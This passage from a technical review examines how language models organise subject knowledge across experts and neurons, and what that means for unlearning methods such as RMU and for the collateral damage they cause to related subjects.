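Researchers who studied OpenMoE, another open model, came to a similar view. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that their work linked routing to the token's identity, so a given word fragment tends to reach the same experts whatever the text is about. Their work also found that routing settled early in training.

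These analyses are evidence against experts that specialise in biology or philosophy, but they could easily miss other kinds of specialisation. With eight experts in a layer, each has to do a lot of unrelated work. Counting tokens by document type also can't reveal an expert that does one narrow job across many types.

Herbst and colleagues looked for narrower specializations, using the model's own vocabulary to define the domains. A language model's output matrix contains a list of numbers for each token the model can produce, and tokens with related meanings or uses tend to have similar lists. The researchers grouped tokens with similar lists into $k$ clusters, varying $k$ from 10 to 5,000. The resulting topics range from about as broad as biology with ten clusters to as narrow as bees and honey with thousands.

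For each expert in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, they recorded which clusters its incoming tokens belonged to, and which clusters its output made more likely. They then compared each distribution with the average for the layer, using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the expert's distribution over clusters, $Q$ is the layer's and $M$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

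$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log_2\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log_2\frac{Q_j}{M_j}.$$

The score is 0 for an expert that matches its layer and close to 1 for an expert that concentrates on something the rest of the layer does not handle. An expert that covers all of medicine would score about as high with ten clusters as with 5,000, but an expert for one narrow task would score much higher with 5,000, because small clusters separate its few tokens from related ones.

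In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for outputs rose sharply, and the score with 5,000 clusters was far above the score with ten. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts carry out narrow tasks and don't cover whole domains. Part of the gap between the two scores comes from the measure itself, since dividing clusters further can never lower the divergence. Their comparison with randomly drawn tokens corrects for small samples but not for this effect. The widening of the gap in late layers is better evidence, but the comparison across depths is rough because the output measure is unreliable in early layers.

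The individual experts are easier to interpret. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of them, based on the 20 passages in which each expert contributed most to its layer's output. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX. Another, near the start of the network, handles the endings of chemical and biological words, such as "-amine" and "-ase". An expert in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to text about Iran's administrative geography. A few resemble subject specialists, including one in OLMoE that works mostly on legal and patent documents.

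The expert for word endings would be hard to classify under a restriction on biology. The words it handles are biochemical, but its function is to assemble long words from fragments, which a model also needs to do when it writes about nutrition or processes a shampoo label.

These descriptions probably cover only part of what each expert does. Herbst and colleagues had a second language model use each description to pick out passages on which the expert was active, and most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, applied the same method to a more varied set of passages, and the average fell to 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. The scores aren't directly comparable. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so answering "active" every time would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 active passages for every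 85 inactive ones, so the same strategy would score 0.26. But they also found that for 19 percent of OLMoE's experts the description was so narrow that it scored zero, which suggests that the passages on which an expert contributes most don't represent everything it does.

### Coherent domains or scattered ones

Lasy and colleagues think that most experts cover several unrelated "micro-domains", meaning narrow topics or constructions. For example, one expert might cover anatomy, a type of legal clause and a cooking technique, while another covers diseases. If experts followed subjects, one expert might instead cover anatomy, diseases and medical procedures.

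To decide between these accounts, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick each expert. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent domain, all 20 of its features should fall into a single cluster. Features drawn at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters, since

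$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6.$$

The average was 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

The experts are therefore somewhat more coherent than chance, but closer to random than to a single cluster. A single cluster is a strict standard, because medicine alone could fill several of the 50 clusters. On the other hand, the figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it and make the experts look even less coherent. The result also depends on which features the autoencoder found.

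Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might scatter subjects in this way. One is that, as in the two-neuron example, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, while closely related topics would interfere with each other. The other is load balancing. Training usually penalises a router for using some experts much more than others, so if a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router can avoid the penalty only by spreading each subject over many experts.

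If load balancing causes most of the scattering, the scattering is partly an effect of how engineers train these models, and networks without a router might organise their knowledge differently.

### Below the level of experts

An expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and subjects might divide those neurons even when they share the expert. Zhou and colleagues investigated this in six models. They used text from five domains: chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. All but code came in two formats, free text and multiple-choice questions, which gave nine groups of 128 documents. They then scored how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output on each group $D$:

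$$I(D) = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big[p(t)\,a(t)\big]^2}.$$

Here $a(t)$ is the neuron's activity on token $t$, $p(t)$ is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert, and $\lVert w \rVert$ is the size of the neuron's effect on the output per unit of activity. A neuron that is very active in an expert the router rarely uses gets a low score.

For each group, the researchers selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in every layer. They split each group's documents in half to test how much the selection depended on which documents were used.

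| Neuron sets compared | Overlap across the six models |
|---|---|
| Two samples from the same group | 58–74% |
| Medicine as free text and medicine as multiple choice | 41–52% (five models) |
| Different domains, free text only | 14–21% |
| Random sets | about 6% |

The domains differ in the neurons they use, and vocabulary doesn't explain most of the difference. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 token types that occurred in every sample of text, the gap between same-group and cross-group overlap kept 74 to 91 percent of its size. Even very common tokens engage different neurons in medicine than in code, which is evidence that a token's identity alone doesn't determine which neurons it engages.

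But the groups also share many neurons. Only 28 to 40 percent of the neurons in a group's top set were exclusive to that group. Some of this overlap is between two formats of one subject, so the percentage exclusive to a subject would be higher.

The exclusive neurons also help to explain why experts look mixed. Zhou and colleagues counted an expert as enriched for a group if the group accounted for a significantly larger share of exclusive neurons in that expert than in the whole layer. On average, 13 to 23 percent of experts were enriched for a given group, and they held 66 to 83 percent of its exclusive neurons. The router also sent these experts a larger combined share of their own group's tokens than of other groups' tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points. An expert can therefore lean towards medicine and still process a lot of text on other subjects, so the lean might barely show in a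 count of routed tokens.

To test whether the models depend on these neurons, Zhou and colleagues switched off the top 10 percent for one group at a time. Without the code neurons, all six models scored at most 0.4 percent on two programming tests where they had scored between 29 and 98 percent. Switching off either set of mathematics neurons lowered scores on a set of school mathematics problems to about 1 percent or less. Switching off a random 10 percent never lowered any test score by more than 16 points.

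The result for medicine is weaker. Scores on PubMedQA, a test of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, fell by 5 to 38 points in five of the six models. They rose in the sixth because the original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions and the damaged one switched to other answers.

Code and mathematics therefore have their own components in the sense defined above. It is not known whether they are separable, because Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had switched off, and those neurons included some shared with other domains. A model that could no longer write coherent text would also score zero on programming, so even the largest drops don't rule out severe damage to the model's other abilities.

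A developer who wanted to use such neurons as a boundary would also have to locate them late in training. Zhou and colleagues found that, during OLMoE's initial training, domains already used distinct sets of neurons after 20 billion tokens, but the ranking of neurons by importance at that point had a correlation of only 0.34 with the final ranking. Later training stages changed the ranking far less, and most of that change came when developers first fine-tuned the model on example answers.

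### Domain specialists in models that process images

The strongest evidence for subject specialists comes from models that take in images as well as text. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared the activity that image patches and text tokens produced in three such models. Text tokens with the most similar activity were usually the same part of speech, while image patches with the most similar activity usually came from the same dataset, such as a set of medical scans or satellite photographs. Colour and position in the image mattered much less.

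Marsili and colleagues then looked for specialist experts without using any example data. A router stores a list of numbers for each expert and tends to pick the expert when the model's internal activity is similar to that list. The researchers passed each list through the model's output matrix to find the tokens it most resembled. They labelled an expert as medical if at least nine of its top ten tokens were medical. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, they found 23 experts for medicine, 44 for mathematics and 34 for remote sensing. Datasets mostly activated the experts with the matching label, although the match was weaker for mathematics in text.

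The researchers also used the labels to choose which experts to update when they trained a model further on medicine, mathematics and remote sensing. Updating only those experts matched or beat full training while changing 22 to 47 percent of the parameters.

At least for images, these results are hard to reconcile with purely scattered experts. Some of the effect may come from appearance, since an X-ray and a satellite photograph differ in much more than colour. Marsili and colleagues compared 200 kinds of object within a single image collection to separate meaning from appearance. Related kinds shared more experts, even when they looked as different as a jellyfish and a sea slug. The correlation between distance in meaning and shared experts was −0.38, so meaning accounts for about 14 percent of the variation.

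Training a model further on a subject is also a different test from removing that subject. Other researchers removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its programming ability. In response to this and similar findings, Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert that takes part in one task may also do others. A medical expert could be a good place to add medical knowledge and still be necessary for describing photographs of people. For text-only models, Marsili and colleagues cite EMO, a method that changes pretraining to encourage modules organised by domain.

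### One piece of arithmetic in several subjects

Counting neurons shows that subjects share components, but not what those components do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced individual computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, and found cases where the model used the same addition circuitry in very different contexts.

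Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers partly by using features that act like entries in a lookup table, rather than in columns as children learn to. One feature described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* becomes active when the numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. It does this for the plain sum 36 + 59, and also when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in values in a spreadsheet. A citation can require addition because a journal's founding year and volume number usually determine the year of publication.

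These tasks belong to arithmetic, scholarship and bookkeeping, but the model uses one feature for all of them, so the feature doesn't fit neatly under any one subject. Removing it to stop the model from dating citations would also make the model worse at spreadsheets, while keeping it for spreadsheets would leave part of the ability to date citations.

This is one traced case, and addition is an unusually general operation. Other parts of the model are shared less. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines circuits specific to one language with circuits that work across languages. The shared circuits were more prominent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. If the same pattern held for subjects, they would become harder to separate as models improved, but a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

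### Divisions by function

Some of the clearest divisions inside networks concern what the model is doing with language, regardless of subject. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that networks represent factual knowledge and toxic language differently. They draw partly on earlier studies, which found that recalling a fact depends on activity at particular tokens, such as the name of the thing the fact is about, and that the tokens that matter vary by layer. Toxic language arises mostly in later layers. Training a model to prefer polite answers left the toxic directions in place and shifted the activity slightly to avoid them.

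Atil and colleagues trained toxicity probes at several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the directions the probes found. For most pairs of layers, the directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. No single direction therefore represents toxicity throughout the network.

They then tried to unlearn toxicity in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An objective like that of RMU, which researchers designed for dangerous knowledge, reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent. Atil and colleagues replaced it with an objective that acts on nine layers at once and pushes the activity $h_i$ at each layer $i$ to be perpendicular to that layer's toxicity direction $d_i$, by minimising

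$$\sum_i (h_i \cdot d_i)^2.$$

This reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 percent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the new objective differs from the old one in both the number of layers and the directions it uses. A direction for virology might also change from layer to layer, and if so, the improvement would be weak evidence about toxicity in particular. Still, the result fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies. Subject labels don't capture this difference, since an abusive message about vaccines and an accurate one have the same subject.

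A network's internal divisions also follow the format of a task. In Zhou and colleagues' six models, the neuron sets for two samples of the same subject overlapped by an average of 61 percent when both samples were free text and 67 percent when both were multiple choice. When the formats differed, the overlap was only 35 percent.

When Zhou and colleagues switched off the neurons they had found with Chinese free text in the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, its score on a Chinese multiple-choice exam fell only from 84 to 77 percent. Switching off the neurons they had found with Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37 percent. In three of the other models, switching off either set brought the score close to chance. Still, a developer who located dangerous biology with multiple-choice questions, such as those in WMDP, might remove the neurons for answering them and leave many of those the model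 uses to write out a laboratory protocol.

### How much subject structure there is

Human subjects are easy to identify from a network's activity. In text models, the neurons that matter differ clearly but only partly from subject to subject. Whole experts divide by subject much less clearly. Most combine unrelated jobs, so removing them is a crude way for a developer to restrict a subject. Targeting sets of neurons is more promising, although most of the neurons that matter for one kind of text also matter for another. Image processing seems to follow subjects more closely than text processing does.

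Even domains as different in vocabulary, grammar and purpose as code, medicine and Chinese shared neurons in these experiments at two to three times the rate expected by chance. Safety restrictions need to separate much more similar subjects, such as work on making a virus more transmissible and work on vaccines against it. Such subjects probably share more neurons than medicine and code do, so the overlaps that Zhou and colleagues measured are probably a lower limit on what a developer would face.

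## Shared structure and the collateral damage of unlearning

To remove a subject from a trained model, developers have to change parameters that other subjects also use. One common method for removing dangerous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it alongside the WMDP test to give other researchers both a target for unlearning and a method to improve on.

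The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, each with four options. Experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing dangerous knowledge would have defeated the purpose, so the questions cover its precursors, components and related topics. For example, some questions cover research that makes known pathogens more transmissible, because someone designing a new virus would need to understand it. Li and colleagues also held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive. A model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the proxy works.

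Using a proxy also makes collateral damage more likely. The forget set consists of material close to the dangerous knowledge, and much of it is nearer to ordinary science than the dangerous knowledge is.

### How RMU works

RMU uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one trained. It acts on the activations at a single layer $\ell$, which was the seventh layer in the smallest model that Li and colleagues tested.

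1. Draw a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, as long as the layer's activity, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction $u$, which stays fixed from then on.
2. Run a text from the forget set through the changing copy. The forget loss measures how far the activity $M(t)$ on each token $t$ is from a target $c\,u$, where the number $c$ sets the target's length. For a text of $T_f$ tokens it is

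$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{T_f}\sum_{t}\lVert M(t) - c\,u\rVert^2.$$

3. Run a text from the retain set through both copies. The retain loss measures how far the changing copy's activity has moved from the frozen copy's activity $M_0(t)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{T_r}\sum_{t}\lVert M(t) - M_0(t)\rVert^2.$$

4. Adjust the parameters of layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects the retained material.
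5. Repeat with new texts, for a few hundred steps at most.

The target is unrelated to biology or hacking. An earlier version of the method pushed the activity in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge, but Li and colleagues found that a random vector of the same length worked equally well. The length is what matters, because later layers can't extract useful information from activity that is so much larger than usual.

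RMU therefore relies only on the two sets of text to determine what to damage and what to spare, without locating where a network stores its knowledge of viruses. It also may not destroy that knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* notes that seemingly erased knowledge often persists after unlearning and that people can recover it in various ways.

### What unlearning cost in 2024

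For the biology forget set, Li and colleagues used the research papers that the WMDP questions were based on. For cybersecurity, they collected passages on offensive techniques from GitHub. They also prepared retain sets of general biology and ordinary programming, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because similar material could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. They therefore used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and did not specifically train the model to preserve general biology or ordinary programming.

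They applied RMU to three models of the time and tested them on WMDP and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. Random guessing would get 25 percent right.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
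| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Average MMLU scores fell by only one or two points, but two of the three models scored no better than chance on virology, and the third, Mixtral, lost 63 percent of its margin over chance. The models lost between 2 and 11 percent of their margin on college biology, which is further from the forget set, and between 40 and 64 percent on computer security.

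Li and colleagues describe the lost knowledge of virology and computer security as introductory and conclude that RMU "unlearns too much". They attribute this to the retain set, Wikitext, because it does not indicate which parts of virology to preserve.

The choice of method affects where the damage falls. Li and colleagues also tried SSD, an older method that weakens the parameters most important to the forget set relative to the retain set. On Zephyr, SSD left WMDP-Bio at 50.2 percent but cut college biology to 46.5 and average MMLU to 40.7. It removed less of the target knowledge than RMU and did far more damage elsewhere. Li and colleagues had adapted SSD from image classification, so a version built for language models might do better.

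These models are now old, and multiple-choice questions test only some of what a model knows. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated test questions about the topics closest to the unlearned material and about broader areas. They found significant losses of harmless knowledge that standard tests had missed.

### How overlap becomes damage

A little geometry shows why the nearest subjects suffer most. Suppose a network represents a forbidden subject with a direction $f$ and a permitted one with a direction $r$, both of length 1. Their dot product $f \cdot r$ is then the cosine of the angle between them. Deleting $f$ from the network's activity leaves the permitted subject with

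$$r' = r - (f \cdot r)\,f, \qquad \lVert r' \rVert^2 = 1 - (f \cdot r)^2.$$

The permitted direction loses 9 percent of its squared length at a cosine of 0.3 and 64 percent at 0.8. If different training could reduce the cosine from 0.8 to 0.3, the loss would fall to about a seventh of its original size.

A subject usually occupies more than one direction. If a developer deletes several mutually perpendicular directions $f_1, \dots, f_k$, their losses add up to $\sum_i (f_i \cdot r)^2$. Ten such directions, each at a cosine of 0.3 to $r$, would together remove 90 percent of its squared length, though each alone would remove only 9 percent. Chance overlap is much less of a problem. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, deleting 100 random perpendicular directions would remove about 100/4,096 of the squared length on average, or 2.4 percent.

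RMU pushes activity towards a target and doesn't delete directions, but overlap does similar harm there. As a simplification, suppose the layer just multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and the method wants to shift the output for $f$ by some vector $s$. The smallest change that achieves this is $\Delta W = s f^\top$. Its effect on the permitted subject is

$$\Delta W\, r = (f \cdot r)\, s,$$

so the permitted subject gets 30 percent of the shift at a cosine of 0.3, and 80 percent at 0.8.

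A retain set can prevent this by requiring the change to leave $r$ unchanged. The method can then use only the part of $f$ that is perpendicular to $r$, so producing the same shift takes a change $1/\sqrt{1-(f\cdot r)^2}$ times as large, which is 1.05 times at a cosine of 0.3 and 1.67 times at 0.8. A larger change can disturb other subjects that the retain set doesn't cover. At a cosine of 1 there is no perpendicular part, so no change can shift one subject without the other. Wikitext, the retain set for RMU in 2024, probably has few articles close to virology, so it would have done little to protect that subject.

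Real layers aren't linear, and squared length doesn't measure knowledge. A network might still use $r'$ well after the 9 percent loss, or it might fail on a few difficult questions that depended on the missing part. Even so, the geometry suggests two ways to reduce damage. Researchers could make the unlearning method more selective, or they could train the network so that its representations overlap less. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes the first approach in response to methods that perturb overlapping representations without regard to individual features.

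### Overlap in the network and in the subject matter

Two subjects can share structure because of how a particular network learned them, or because both require some of the same facts. Reducing overlap in the network would not remove the damage that comes from shared facts.

The addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the model uses for both citations and spreadsheets, might be a case of the first kind. Another network could have learned a separate adder for each task, which would be wasteful but would let a developer remove one without affecting the other.

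Secure coding is a case of the second kind. A programmer who checks code that copies a user's input into memory needs to know that an overlong input can overwrite whatever is stored next to it, and an attacker starts from the same fact. The Center for AI Safety says more generally, in its summary of *The WMDP Benchmark*, that knowledge of attackers' tactics helps defenders find and remove vulnerabilities. Any competent assistant for secure coding would have this knowledge, however its parameters were arranged.

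A network could store such a fact twice, once for writing exploits and once for reviewing code. Removing the first copy would then leave code review intact only because the second copy remained, and an attacker could still get the fact by asking about code review.

Li and colleagues tried to limit this problem by writing questions mainly about offensive knowledge. They also suggested giving approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, access to the original model. They did not apply unlearning to chemistry, because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

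One rough way to separate the two causes is to train another model from scratch without the forget set. Let $\ell_0$ be the original model's loss on the adjacent set, $\ell_u$ the loss after unlearning and $\ell_f$ the loss of the model trained on filtered data. The total damage is then

$$\ell_u - \ell_0 = (\ell_f - \ell_0) + (\ell_u - \ell_f).$$

The first term measures how much ability in the adjacent subject a model loses when the forbidden material is left out of its training. The second measures the additional loss caused by the unlearning method. Both are imperfect, because the filtered model can learn some of the missing facts from other texts, and an unlearning method can damage a network for reasons other than overlap between the subjects.

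Rathi and Radford's filter for medicine lowered biology scores only slightly, which suggests that the first term can be small even for closely related subjects. The 2024 results for virology don't include a comparable filtered model, so we can't tell how much of the loss was avoidable. But the virology questions were introductory, and answering them probably doesn't require knowing how to rebuild a virus from genetic material.

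### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

Researchers had long suspected that overlap inside a network makes unlearning more destructive, but their evidence was indirect because they had varied the data or the unlearning method while using the same model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt instead varied the model and kept the data and methods fixed.

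They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, which is about 3.7 billion tokens. They used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to divide the articles into three sets. The forget set was biology, about 3.7 percent of the tokens. The adjacent set was medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The retain set was everything else, including geography, culture and the remaining sciences. The definitions used so far include the adjacent set in the retain set, but this experiment kept the two separate.

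Wybitul and colleagues varied the entanglement with Selective Gradient Masking, a training method that concentrates knowledge of a chosen subject in a small group of parameters. They applied it to the six models for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training steps, with ordinary training before that. They didn't remove the biology parameters afterwards or give the unlearning methods any information about where those parameters were.

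They then checked that the models differed in entanglement. For each pair of sets, they took 1,024 test examples, averaged the last layer's activity over each text and scaled the result to length 1. This turned each set into a cloud of points, one per text, and they compared the clouds in three ways.

- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each cloud with the separation between the clouds. A lower score means less entanglement.
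- Maximum mean discrepancy asks whether points are more similar to others in their own cloud than to points in the other. If $k$ is a similarity that falls with distance, $x$ and $x'$ are drawn from one cloud and $y$ and $y'$ from the other, the squared discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other. The researchers projected both clouds onto a line, paired the points in order along it and averaged the squared gaps, then averaged the result over 512 random lines. A higher value means less entanglement.

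By all three measures, biology moved further from both the retain set and the adjacent set as the share of masked training rose. The biggest change came between 40 and 60 percent, so the six models looked more like two clusters of three than an even series. Biology separated from the adjacent set about two-thirds as much as from the retain set.

As a control, the researchers measured the distance between the retain and adjacent sets, which the training had treated alike. This distance also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much. They suspect it grew because adjacent articles contain unlabelled biology. For example, an article on a disease may explain how the bacterium that causes it reproduces, and the training could have moved some of that knowledge towards the biology parameters.

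### Three unlearning methods on the same models

Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model. One was RMU. Another, Weighted Gradient Ascent, trains the model to predict retain texts better and forget texts worse. It minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}_w(\text{forget}),$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the ordinary prediction loss and $\mathrm{CE}_w$ is a version that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. The method therefore concentrates on the biology that the model knows best.

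The third, Weight Divergence Regularization, rewards the model for moving its $n$ parameters $\theta_i$ away from their original values $\theta_{0,i}$ while it continues to train on the retain set:

$$\mathrm{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

The forget set doesn't appear in this formula. Biology knowledge erodes because nothing in the training protects it, and nothing protects knowledge of the adjacent subjects either.

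The researchers tried four to six settings of each method and ran each setting five times. They stopped a run once the model predicted biology noticeably worse than a model that had never trained on biology articles, since any further rise in the loss would reflect general damage. For each model and method, they plotted the best trade-offs between forgetting biology and keeping the rest. The comparisons below use the point where loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which lowered the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens by about a third.

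| Method | Extra loss on the retain set, least entangled models against the most entangled | Extra loss on the adjacent set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Gradient Ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight Divergence Regularization | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Same order of models, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

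Weighted Gradient Ascent gave the clearest result. The fully entangled model lost the most performance on the retain set at every level of forgetting, and the six models split into the same two clusters as on the entanglement measures. Weight Divergence Regularization showed differences in the same direction, but they are too small to prove much on their own. This method may depend less on entanglement because it doesn't target biology.

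RMU's fourfold difference is between very small amounts of damage. On the retain set, RMU did about a hundredth of the damage that Weight Divergence Regularization did. The model with 20 percent masked training also broke the pattern by doing about as well as the least entangled models. On the adjacent set, the damage was again so small that Wybitul and colleagues think their experiment couldn't have detected an order among the models even if there was one. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that less entanglement protects the closest subjects from RMU, whose damage to virology and computer security was so visible in 2024.

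Weighted Gradient Ascent's result on adjacent subjects is more encouraging. All six models were trained on the same articles, so biology and medicine overlapped equally in subject matter for each of them. The method still did about four times as much damage to the adjacent subjects in the fully entangled model. At least at this level of forgetting, most of that damage was therefore avoidable rather than an inevitable result of removing facts that medicine also relies on. The less entangled models may have kept some of those facts in a second copy learned from medical articles, in which case medical knowledge survived partly because some biology knowledge did.

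### What the experiment can establish

All the models had the same forget and retain texts and went through the same unlearning methods with the same range of settings. The less entangled models therefore can't have done better because their forget set was easier to separate from the retain set or because their unlearning method was gentler. Earlier studies could not rule out either explanation.

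The experiment can't show that entanglement alone made the difference, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. Changing how a model trains may also change other properties, most obviously localisation, or where in the network the knowledge is stored. Selective Gradient Masking is designed to concentrate a subject in a few parameters, which could make unlearning cleaner even if the representations overlapped just as much. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare models with the same localisation but different degrees of entanglement.

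Wybitul and colleagues define entanglement as shared representations, processing or parameters, but they measured only the averaged activity in the last of 16 layers. Wide separation between biology and other subjects in that layer shows that biology is easy to read from the network's activity, but the subjects may still share components. RMU also acted on layer 7, where the overlap could have been different.

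The experiment was small, with one model for each level of masked training, and the five runs repeated the unlearning but not the original training. The models fell into two clusters, so the evidence is closer to a comparison between two groups of three than to a smooth relationship across six levels. The models also had different losses before unlearning, so raising the loss by 0.4 may not have removed the same share of each model's biology knowledge.

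The models were very small by current standards, and the experiment separated all of biology from other subjects rather than dangerous virology from harmless virology. Even so, an intervention that reduced measured overlap made unlearning cleaner under all three methods, which is better evidence than the earlier correlations. Developers can apparently reduce some collateral damage before they know which unlearning method they will use, as long as they choose the subject before training ends.

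### Entanglement among the forgotten facts

Other researchers use "entanglement" to mean connections within the material to be forgotten. Shah and Le (2025) asked in *The Limits of Obliviate* whether well-connected facts are harder to unlearn. They made four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters forget either the Harry Potter novels or a set of facts about US senators.

Their measure is calculated from text alone, without using the network's internals. For Harry Potter, they built a graph of 1,296 characters, places, objects and events, and linked those that appear in the same chapters. A prompt gets a high entanglement score if the things it mentions have many strong links at short distances. A question that mentions Harry and Voldemort would score higher than one about a shopkeeper who appears once.

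Shah and Le compared two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains a model to give generic continuations in place of the ones it should forget. GA+KL raises the loss on the forgotten text while penalising changes to the model's other predictions. Across 28,800 prompts, they estimated how the entanglement score affected the chance of a factual answer, controlling for factors such as model size and the wording of the request.

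In the original models, each extra point of entanglement multiplied the odds of a factual answer by about 2.4. After WHP, the factor fell to about 1.3, so the best-connected facts still leaked most. After GA+KL, it was about 0.57, so the best-connected facts leaked least. This reversal appeared in all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and Le suggest that WHP leaves the path to a fact intact but overrides it, whereas GA+KL disrupts the path itself. This explanation fits the results, but they inferred it from the models' answers and didn't trace any paths inside the network.

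The finding doesn't contradict the result from the six Wikipedia models, because the two studies measured different things. Wybitul and colleagues asked how much retained knowledge suffers when it overlaps with forgotten knowledge in the network. Shah and Le used connections in a text to predict which forgotten facts remain available. A network might represent two characters from the same chapters in different ways. The score also depends on the prompt's wording, so the same fact can score high in one question and low in another.

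Whether a well-connected fact survives unlearning depends on the method, which counts against treating entanglement as a fixed obstacle to removing any fact. A low rate of factual answers can also hide another kind of damage. After GA+KL, the prompts with the highest entanglement scores were the least likely to get a true answer and more likely than others to get an invented one.

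## How a restricted skill can arise from permitted material

Developers who filter out a subject or make a model unlearn it choose a set of documents, tokens or facts to remove. Removing all of them can still leave the model with the restricted skill. The model may infer the missing facts from others it knows, or learn the skill from material about something else.

### Facts that follow from other facts

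Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate inference with an invented family. Suppose a model should forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts those two facts can work out the third. (The rules of this family don't allow for stepchildren.)

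Let $K$ be the set of facts a model knows and $R$ a set of rules for deriving facts from other facts. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ is the smallest set that contains $K$ and also everything the rules yield when someone applies them repeatedly, until they produce nothing new. If an unlearning method removes the facts $U$ from $K$, the model has deeply unlearned a fact $f$ only if

$$f \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R).$$

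When $f$ itself has gone but remains in the closure, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial.

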